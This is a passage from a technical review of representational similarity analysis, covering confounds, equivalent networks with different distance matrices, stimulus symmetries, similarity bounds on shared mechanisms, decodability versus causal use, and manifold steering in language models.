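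A second copy of VGG-16 was trained on the altered photographs. It classified them perfectly but did no better than chance on unaltered ones, so it relied on the pixel. The first network did equally well on both, so it ignored the pixel. Yet on altered photographs, the correlation between the two networks' RDMs was close to the noise ceiling and about as high as between two normally trained networks. Other copies were trained with pixel locations that were unrelated or negatively related to the first network's distances. They also classified the altered photographs perfectly but matched the first network much less well, so the match depended on the arrangement of the pixels, not just on learning the same categories.

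The researchers repeated the test with brain recordings in place of the first network. For the monkey pictures, they used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels because there were too few pictures for a network to learn from a single pixel.

| System to match | Pictures | How the clue's locations were chosen | Match of the clue-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another VGG-16 | Ten categories | To fit that network's distances | Close to the noise ceiling |
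| Monkey IT | 3,200 in eight categories | To fit the monkeys' distances | As good as a normally trained network's |
| Human IT | 910 in six categories | By hand, from the hierarchy of categories | As good as a normally trained network's |

The human test is the most relevant to ordinary research because it didn't use the brain data to place the pixels. The researchers followed only a rough grouping, putting the pixels for animate categories nearer to one another than to those for inanimate ones, and doing the same for faces and bodies. When they chose the locations at random, the match was significantly worse. Many picture sets have a similar hierarchy, and dogs look more like cats than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so any of these features could produce similar distances.

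But matching a normally trained network is easier than matching a brain. For nearly the same human data, even the best layer in the 2014 study fell short of the noise ceiling. A layer may reach a score like this by reproducing the layout of a few broad categories, without explaining everything in the brain's RDM.

The monkeys and people also never saw the clues, because the brain data came from earlier experiments with unaltered pictures. On unaltered pictures, the networks that relied on the patch matched monkey IT poorly. In a real study, both systems normally receive the same pictures, so a confound would have to be in those pictures already. Dujmović and colleagues claim that mistaken inferences are "not just possible but also probable", but their evidence better fits their acknowledgement that the results can't show whether such confounds explain any existing finding.

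A pixel that marks a category has the same value in every picture from that category, so it can't help a network tell two tools apart. Category layout alone therefore doesn't easily explain the match between human and monkey IT within natural objects and within artificial objects. The match could still depend on a confound that varies within categories, such as overall shape.

### What better stimuli and more models can rule out

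Researchers can design the inputs so that the candidate features vary independently. For example, they could use a glossy and a matt version of every object to distinguish shape from reflectance. This works for features that someone has thought of, but photographs contain too many features and combinations to separate them all. Statistical controls have the same limitation, because regression can remove the effect of a known confound but not an unknown one. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't help if the confound is in both the training and the test data.

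Testing on new inputs can expose confounds that nobody has identified, provided the inputs break the link between the confounded features. The networks that relied on a pixel, for example, failed on photographs without one. New photographs from the same source probably wouldn't break the link, which also limits what a bootstrap over pictures can establish. Dujmović and colleagues recommend a wider variety of data sets, including "controversial stimuli", which Golan and colleagues designed to make competing models give different answers. Such inputs can distinguish between the models an analyst already has, but not between two systems that differ in a way none of those models captures.

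Comparing many models helps to eliminate those that match poorly, such as the networks with randomly placed pixels. It would not have eliminated the network with hierarchically placed pixels, which tied with the normal one. It also cannot reveal a better explanation that nobody included. It is most useful when each model RDM represents a clear hypothesis, for example that differences in brightness explain the distances. Dujmović and colleagues endorse this use. They also suggest combining RSA with methods such as CKA, but CKA is a weak second check here because it uses the same information about distances. A confound that reproduces one system's distances will usually raise both scores.

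One could also reply to Fodor and Lepore that content consists only of relations among patterns, so the pixel network and the normal one do represent the same things. But the two networks have quite different RDMs on unaltered photographs, so whether they represent the same things would depend on the test set. The reply also would not show that the networks process their inputs similarly, because it leaves open how each one computes its answers.

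### The same function with different distances

As the earlier example of a rescaled hidden unit showed, distances can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when this happens in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes the output y = W₂W₁x from an input x, and its hidden pattern is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the hidden pattern to Qh. The distances between hidden patterns are guaranteed to stay the same only if Q is a rotation or a reflection.

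In a small example, each letter has two input values. The first is 1 if the letter is round and 0 if it is thin, and the second is 1 for a vowel and 0 for a consonant. Then a is (1, 1), c is (1, 0), i is (0, 1) and l is (0, 0). Networks E and F must both reproduce the two values.

| | Network E | Network F |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 3) |
| Rows of W₂ | (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) |
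| Hidden patterns for a, c, i, l | (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 3), (1, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) |
| a–c and i–l (same shape) | 1 | 3 |
| a–i and c–l (both vowels or both consonants) | 3 | 1 |
| a–l and c–i (nothing in common) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In both networks, W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, so they give the same output for every input, including inputs that aren't letters. But their RDMs correlate at −0.38. An analyst would conclude that E mainly groups letters by shape and that F mainly groups them into vowels and consonants. This correctly describes the distances, but the output layer undoes the difference between the networks.

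It is just as easy to construct networks that compute different functions but have perfectly correlated RDMs. If we keep E's W₁ and swap the rows of W₂, the new network gives its two outputs in the opposite order, but its RDM still has a correlation of 1 with E's.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution, all of which have the lowest possible training error:

- General solutions have no further restriction.
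- Least-squares solutions also minimise the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum of all squared hidden activations on the training inputs plus all squared weights in W₂.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions minimise the sum of all squared weights in W₁ and W₂.

The first two types allow almost any RDM, because they restrict at most the overall calculation W₂W₁, which is the same for E and F. Braun and colleagues could choose the weights so that a plot of the hidden patterns looked like an elephant.

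The last two types fix the RDM because they restrict how the calculation is divided between the layers. In our example, if we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weight by q, we have to divide its outgoing weight by q to keep the output the same, so the squared weights add up to q² + 1/q². This sum is 2 when q is 1, but 9.11 for the unit in E with a q of 3. Two networks with the smallest total can still differ by a rotation of their hidden patterns, so their units may not obviously match, but their RDMs must be identical.

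Minimizing the weight norm and minimizing the representation norm lead to different RDMs. For our four letters, the two RDMs have a correlation of 0.86, even though the networks compute the same function. In a task where Braun and colleagues' networks learned the places of items in a hierarchy, both solutions reflected the hierarchy, but the minimum weight-norm solution also reflected similarities among the inputs.

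Braun and colleagues then varied the networks' weights at random while making sure they still solved the same task. The correlation between two RDMs fluctuated unpredictably if either network had a least-squares solution, and stayed constant if both had solutions of the last two types. A low correlation is therefore evidence that two networks do different things only if we know what kind of solution each has.

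This analysis does not describe how networks learn or how much freedom trained networks use in practice, but it does suggest what might restrict them. Robustness to noise in the weights determines the RDM because it favours minimum representation-norm solutions, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not determine it. Training methods that keep weights small may have a similar effect to robustness to weight noise. This could help explain why Laakso and Cottrell's networks agreed so well when they shared an encoding.

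Braun and colleagues also changed the weights of a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They made the hidden patterns for 1,024 images together look like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. A simpler change is to add hidden units whose outgoing weights are 0, which can alter the RDM by any amount without affecting any output.

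### Inputs with a symmetry

A much more modest change than an arbitrary matrix Q is enough to alter an RDM. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider units that respond to directions around a circle. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Four units with preferred directions 90° apart cover the circle.

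If no direction is special for the task, turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ gives an equally good code but changes the distances. For inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and a φ between 0° and 90°, the patterns for neighbouring inputs have an inner product of sin φ × cos φ, while the patterns for opposite inputs have an inner product of 0.

| Turn φ | Distance between neighbouring inputs | Distance between opposite inputs |
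|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Without rotation, each of the four inputs activates exactly one unit. All the distances are equal, so the RDM looks like that of four unrelated categories. After a 45° rotation, each input activates two units equally and shares one of them with each neighbour, so the RDM shows a ring. An analyst might mistake these for two different kinds of code, although one is only a rotated version of the other.

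The same can happen with any symmetry of the inputs, such as rotation or reflection. If h(x) is the pattern for input x and g is one of the symmetry's transformations, the transformed code is h(g⁻¹x). The RDM stays the same for every set of inputs if there is an orthogonal matrix O (a rotation or reflection of the state space) such that h(g⁻¹x) = O h(x) for all x. For tables of inner products, this condition is both sufficient and necessary. Setting negative values in the patterns to 0 usually breaks the condition.

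Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also prove that such a change leaves performance unchanged on any task that respects the symmetry, as long as the readout changes to match. This also holds under common models of neural noise, but not for tasks where orientation matters, such as telling a 6 from a 9.

With many broadly tuned units, the effect almost disappears. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, turning the code changes the cosine similarity of two inputs by at most (2/n) × tan(π/n). This limit is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.004 for forty. The effect remains larger if units respond to only a narrow range of directions, or if training leaves few distinct units. In some runs with 15 units, noisy training aligned them all with four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

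To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated the turn of each network's code from its hidden units. The CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their turns grew (correlation −0.91), while the error in reproducing the images was almost unrelated to the turn (correlation 0.03). This is good evidence that independently trained networks can have different distance patterns and still do a task equally well, but the researchers chose a task with a single, exact symmetry.

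They also found that rotating images changed the similarity structure in standard vision models, including DINOv2. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, because object recognition probably isn't exactly invariant to rotation.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest using a measure of similarity that ignores the symmetry, which generally requires knowing what the symmetry is. For the circle, an analyst could rotate the inputs to one network by various angles, compute an RDM each time and keep the one that best matches the other network's RDM. The relabelling test would have to repeat this search for every relabelling, or the best match would look more significant than it is. They know of no such remedy for photographs whose symmetries nobody has worked out.

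### How far similarity limits a shared interpretation

However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that representational similarity does constrain a shared mechanism under certain conditions. The paper aims to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm.

A network's circuit consists of the variables and calculations that produce its output on a task. An interpretation is a simpler causal model of the circuit, such as "sort the list, then check for repeats". The mapping from the circuit to the interpretation must preserve causes and effects, so that changing a variable in one corresponds to a change in the other. An implementation is any set of weights on a given architecture that has this interpretation.

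Sun and Toneva then treat two interpretations, A₁ and A₂, as equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance d_interp(A₁, A₂) measures how far they are from being equivalent. To calculate it, we find the distance from each implementation of A₁ to the nearest implementation of A₂, do the same in the other direction, and take the largest of these distances. Each interpretation also has a compression κ, the largest distance between any two of its implementations. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, so its κ is large.

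Their measure of representational similarity, d_repr, is the error that remains when a linear calculation predicts each network's hidden patterns from the other's. It is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. The results depend on four main assumptions:

- A small change in a circuit changes its hidden patterns by at most a fixed multiple, L.
- The two networks' outputs differ by less than Δ on the task.
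- The distance between implementations depends on features that can be recovered from the hidden patterns with an error below ω.
- In each network, a linear calculation can predict the output from each layer's patterns, and the patterns from the output, with an error below δ₁ for the first network and δ₂ for the second.

If the second interpretation also has a suitable implementation on the first network's architecture, the upper bound is

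d_interp(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The lower bound applies to any ε for which the two interpretations are equivalent to within ε:

ε ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ are 0.4, δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.05, Δ is 0.02, ω is 0.03 and L is 1. If d_repr is 0.9, the interpretations must be at least 0.39 apart. If d_repr is 0, they can still be up to 0.98 apart, mostly because of the compression terms κ₁ and κ₂. A large difference in representations can therefore rule out a shared interpretation, but a perfect match guarantees one only if each interpretation is specific enough to have a small κ. The guarantee is weakest for processing overviews such as "first groups letters by shape, then separates vowels from consonants", because they fit many networks.

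The bounds don't apply to a correlation between RDMs. Networks E and F, for example, have the same function but quite different RDMs. They don't conflict with the lower bound, because they would match perfectly by a measure based on linear regression, which would predict either network's patterns from the other's without error.

The fourth assumption is also restrictive, because it requires most of what each layer contains to be predictable from the output. If a network reports only whether a letter is a vowel, an early layer that also separates letters by shape violates this assumption. The ring of four units has a similar problem, since its hidden patterns are not a linear function of the direction it has to reproduce. In such cases δ is large, and neither bound is very informative.

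Sun and Toneva's practical test, Congruity, assesses whether two networks share an interpretation. It generates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task, then checks how often a network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network. If the two share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if a network is always more similar to its own variant.

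The researchers tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores were high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures, and were 0.01 between sorting networks and duplicate-finding networks. Because the researchers knew the true procedures, the results are strong evidence that the test can detect differences in how networks compute, at least on a small artificial task.

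In a language task, the models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 family of models and a different one in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

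A comparison with variants is a more useful standard than a correlation alone, but it may miss some confounds. On altered photographs, Dujmović and colleagues' pixel network matched a normal network about as well as another normal network did, so a similar test based on RDMs might wrongly suggest that the pixel network and the normal network used the same procedure. Congruity also requires more than activation patterns. To generate the variants, the analyst has to find out which components can be changed without affecting the network's behaviour, which is rarely possible for a brain.

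## Whether a network uses the structure an analysis finds

An analyst who finds a cluster or an arrangement of distances in one layer of a network also has to find out whether that structure affects the network's behaviour.

A distinction is present in a layer if someone can recover it from the layer's activation patterns. The network uses the distinction if later layers respond to it, so that changing only the part of the pattern that encodes it changes the output predictably.

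Suppose network G has the same hidden patterns as network E: (3, 1) for a, (3, 0) for c, (0, 1) for i and (0, 0) for l. Its only output unit indicates whether the letter is a vowel, with weights of 0 and 1 from the two hidden units. A cluster tree divides these letters by shape, which accounts for 90% of the variance in the layer. Setting the first hidden unit to its average of 1.5 for every letter removes this division but doesn't change the output. If we set the second unit to its average of 0.5 instead, the output no longer distinguishes vowels from consonants.

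A network can contain distinctions it doesn't use even before training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that they could recover the value of one input from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The random weights had passed the value along, although the network had not yet learned to use it.

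The usual way to test whether a property is present in a network's activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising individual words, so researchers also train probes on random labels for comparison. Even a good probe shows only that the property is present, not that the network uses it. To test for use, Elazar and colleagues found the direction from which a probe predicted a property, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

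### An easy feature and a hard one

In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks with two outputs on inputs of 32 binary digits. One output was trained on an easy feature, the value of a single digit, and the other on a hard feature, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were irrelevant. The networks learned both features perfectly, even for new inputs. Both outputs were computed from weighted sums of the activations in the same last hidden layer.

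The researchers then predicted the layer's activation patterns from the value of one feature and calculated how much of the variance this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

We can work out how this affects the distances. Suppose the shares are exactly 50% and 5%, and the rest of the variance is unrelated to either feature. If the total variance is 1, the average squared distances are:

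| Two inputs | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same easy and hard features | 0.9 |
| Different hard feature only | 1.1 |
| Different easy feature only | 2.9 |
| Different easy and hard features | 3.1 |

A candidate RDM of 0s and 1s could have a correlation with the layer's squared distances as high as 0.995 for the easy feature, but no higher than 0.10 for the hard feature. A cluster tree would probably also divide the inputs by the easy feature first, and it might not divide them by the hard feature at all.

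Principal component analysis was similarly biased toward the easy feature. On the first two components, the patterns formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, while the hard feature had no visible effect. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to perform above chance on the hard feature. Training a network on additional easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

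One RSA experiment compared sets of five networks, each set trained on a different combination of features. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on only the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more similar to networks trained on several easy features than to other networks trained on the same hard features.

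This last result is a problem for the noise ceiling. If the networks with hard features were brains, we would estimate the ceiling from how well they agreed with one another. A model that computed only the easy features could reach this ceiling without being able to do the brains' task.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the imbalance. One is that networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The other is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate results, so the feature's variance can be spread over patterns that differ between networks. The gap disappeared when the researchers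 counted the variance from every combination of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first.

However, easy features don't always take up more variance than hard ones. In networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, hard features took up slightly more. In one set of image classifiers with residual connections, shape took up more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. An analyst therefore can't correct the distances by assuming that easy features always take up too much variance.

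### Both features affect the output

To test whether the network used the features, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average pattern without each feature from the average pattern with it. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference at the last hidden layer. Using the easy feature's difference flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and left all its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Using the hard feature's difference did the reverse, unless the change was extremely large.

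The network therefore uses both features, although the hard one has almost no effect on the distances between its activation patterns. Two inputs that differ only in the hard feature can lie close together and still get different answers, which is another exception to Shea's argument that the next layer treats nearby points alike.

One could object that calling these differences biases is misleading, because the distances correctly reflect something about the network. Flipping the network's answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping its answer about the easy one. With variance shares of 5% for the hard feature and 50% for the easy one, the average patterns for the hard feature's two values are only about a third as far apart as those for the easy feature, so a small disturbance is more likely to affect the hard answer. The larger variance also matters for later learning.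 When the researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both features were highly predictive.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences are real and have such effects, but they criticize treating variance as a measure of a feature's importance to the network. The objection doesn't refute this criticism, because the network was trained to report both features and did so equally well.

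### Computing with encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which is a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step gives an encrypted result, which someone with the key can decrypt to get the correct answer.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption works for addition. Suppose we encrypt a digit by adding a secret random number and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With secret numbers of 9 and 3, the digits 3 and 4 become 2 and 7. Adding the encrypted digits gives 9. The secret numbers add up to 12, which ends in 2, and subtracting 2 from 9 gives 7, the sum of 3 and 4. If every digit gets a new secret number, the distances among the encrypted digits contain no information about the original ones. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

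A system could therefore compute systematically with information that no cluster tree or RDM would reveal. Intervening on the system would still change its output. In the toy version, lowering the encrypted 2 to 1 lowers the decrypted answer from 7 to 6. But an analyst without the key would not know what the change meant.

This example proves only that a system's representations can differ this much from the computation it performs. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. That would help explain why RSA often finds a match between them. Less encouragingly, the match may come mostly from easy features that dominate the representations in every system.

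### Removing a structure

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) removed a geometric structure from small two-layer transformers. The networks learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The nesting forms a tree, so the distance between any two brackets can be measured by counting the steps between them in the tree.

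The researchers trained a probe to find directions in the activation patterns along which distances matched these tree distances. They then removed those directions and measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Change in accuracy, tree-distance directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
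|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing a few tree-distance directions had almost no effect, and even removing many did less damage than removing random ones. The networks clearly depended on a single attention link. At each closing bracket, the second layer directed over 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. In four harder versions of the task, blocking this link reduced accuracy by 0.967 on average, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

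This is fairly good evidence that the last step didn't depend on the tree distances. But the structure was faint, since the probe's predictions correlated with the true distances at only 0.35. The probe also read the output of the final layer, and the researchers seem to have removed the directions there too. Attention had already retrieved the matching bracket by then, so removing them could not test whether the network had used the distances to find it.

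Another experiment suggests that the network did use the structure. An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current position (the query) with one from each earlier position (the key). When Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They concluded that the directions help determine where the head attends. A comparison with random directions would make this result stronger, because removing random directions was also very damaging in the first experiment.

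The choice of layer matters in vision networks too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens with ones from another picture changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from these tokens. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the object tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. An analyst using only probes would have chosen the wrong layer to explain how the network counts.

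Even in the right layer, an analyst may choose the wrong directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that uses a language model's activations to classify statements as true or false. It broke the probe's direction down into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation pattern as a combination of a few learned directions. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

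### Moving along a curve

In some networks, the arrangement of the activation patterns affects later processing. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B processes questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activation patterns for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. The seven days formed a loop in calendar order. The model's output probabilities formed a similar loop, because the model gave most of the probability to the correct day and much of the rest to the days next to it.

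The researchers then moved the model's activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday and then to Wednesday on the way. Along a straight line, the most probable answer jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and near the middle of some lines, unrelated words became more probable than any single day.

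They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The first two columns of numbers below show how closely distances between activation patterns correlate with distances along the curve of outputs. The last two show how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal outputs during the move, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
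|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

An ordinary Euclidean RDM contains straight-line distances, which predicted the outputs less well in all four tasks. This supports using the variant of topological RSA that measures distance from neighbour to neighbour.

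The correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look. If both curves pass through the ages in order, the distance along either one increases with the number of years between two ages, even if the points are scattered irregularly. The change from Monday to Thursday may be orderly for a similar reason, since the curve passes through the points for Tuesday and Wednesday. Repeating the test with a curve through the days in scrambled order would show how much of the result depends on the loop.

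Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which partly addresses this concern. They chose a series of outputs along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce them, without requiring them to follow the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path these activations took, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 47% and 24%.

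Together, these tests are good evidence that the later layers respond to where a pattern lies relative to the curve. They don't show that the model uses the loop to add four days to Monday, because the researchers averaged the patterns by answer in a late layer, and the model may have computed the answer in an earlier one.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model predicted numbers that followed a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers moved the activations from those for an average of 300 towards those for an average of 700. When they moved in a straight line, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their average reached 500. Following the curve kept the spread close to its original value of 100.

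Interventions like these can test only the structures an analyst has thought of. Someone who studied the first principal components of the network with an easy and a hard feature would find the easy feature, confirm by intervention that it mattered, and might still miss the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can mask the effect of another that normally contributes to the same output. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the structures found so far account for all of it. In their own network, this check would reveal that something was missing, because the easy feature can't explain the network's answers about the hard one. The check is much harder to do for a language model.

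### When a structure counts as a representation

Philosophers disagree about whether structures found by RSA are representations. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, adopt the term "provisional representations" from the philosopher Roskies (2021), who discusses RSA of brain scans. Roskies sets several conditions for a representation in the brain:

- It needs a physical vehicle, as distinct from its content.
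- It must have a function in the system, which has to use it in a way that helps explain behaviour.
- Natural facts must be enough to fix its content.
- It must be possible for it to misrepresent.

Roskies thinks RSA can reveal something about content, because it shows which inputs produce similar activity in a brain region and how these similarities change from one region to the next. But a voxel is a unit of measurement without causal powers of its own, so a pattern of voxels can only be a proxy for the real vehicle of that content, which is probably the activity of particular groups of neurons. RSA also doesn't show that later processes use the information.

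Linking RSA to behaviour reduces this second problem. Roskies cites a study by Charest and colleagues in which differences between people's RDMs predicted differences in how they judged the similarity of familiar objects. Roskies also compares RSA with an experiment in which people took longer to recognise a rotated shape the further it had been turned. Psychologists inferred that people rotate a mental image, although reaction times give no access to the image's vehicle. Someone who accepts that inference should not dismiss RSA just because it doesn't identify the vehicle. The comparison is less helpful on the question of use, as Roskies acknowledges, because psychologists proposed the mental image to explain the reaction times, while many RSA studies don't try to explain behaviour.

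Artificial networks largely avoid the first problem, because activation values directly cause what happens in the next layer. Interventions can address the second.

Mamak and Miłkowski understand RSA as detecting correspondences between two ways of classifying things. Suppose we classify letters as vowels or consonants, and the hidden patterns of network A by cluster, and we match vowels with the first cluster. The correspondence is perfect if a pattern falls in the first cluster exactly when the letter that produced it is a vowel. The badly printed d is an exception, because its pattern fell among the vowels. The framework allows such exceptions by letting correspondences hold to a degree.

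RSA involves one correspondence between inputs and a system's activation patterns, and another between distances in that system and distances in a second system. The same patterns can take part in several correspondences, as when one layer groups letters both by shape and by whether they are vowels. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that this explains why clusters in the brain so often match meaningful categories, which would be puzzling if the brain's code were arbitrary.

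They think representation requires more than correspondence. The similarity must also guide the system's actions, and the system must be able to detect its own errors, for example by checking one source of information against another. RSA can't show that either condition is met, so they recommend using it to decide where to look for the mechanisms that check and use the information.

The network with an easy and a hard feature is a good test of both accounts. Its activation patterns are the vehicles, and the interventions show that both features affect the outputs as expected. Training arguably gives both features the function of producing correct answers. Misrepresentation is also possible, because pushing a pattern to the wrong side of either distinction produces a wrong answer, so both features seem to meet Roskies's conditions. They also meet the simpler standard in *Representation biases*,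 which requires that an analyst can reliably decode a feature and that changing it affects behaviour as expected. An analyst using only RSA would probably have proposed only the easy feature as a candidate.

Neither feature meets Mamak and Miłkowski's conditions. The network passes information in one direction and has nothing that compares its answer with another source. The training program compared the network's answers with the correct ones, but it was not part of the network and stopped when training ended. Their standard would exclude most of the simple classifiers that researchers have studied with clustering and RSA. The standard may be reasonable for a theory of minds, but it is stricter than we need to explain how a classifier gets its answers. For that, it is enough that later layers use the feature.

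Mamak and Miłkowski also consider the objection that the patterns RSA finds might have no effect on what a system does. They reply that it would be a strange coincidence for meaningful structure to appear consistently if it had no causal role. But this reply calls for caution, since the untrained network's last hidden layer contained the easy feature almost perfectly simply because random weights had preserved the input.
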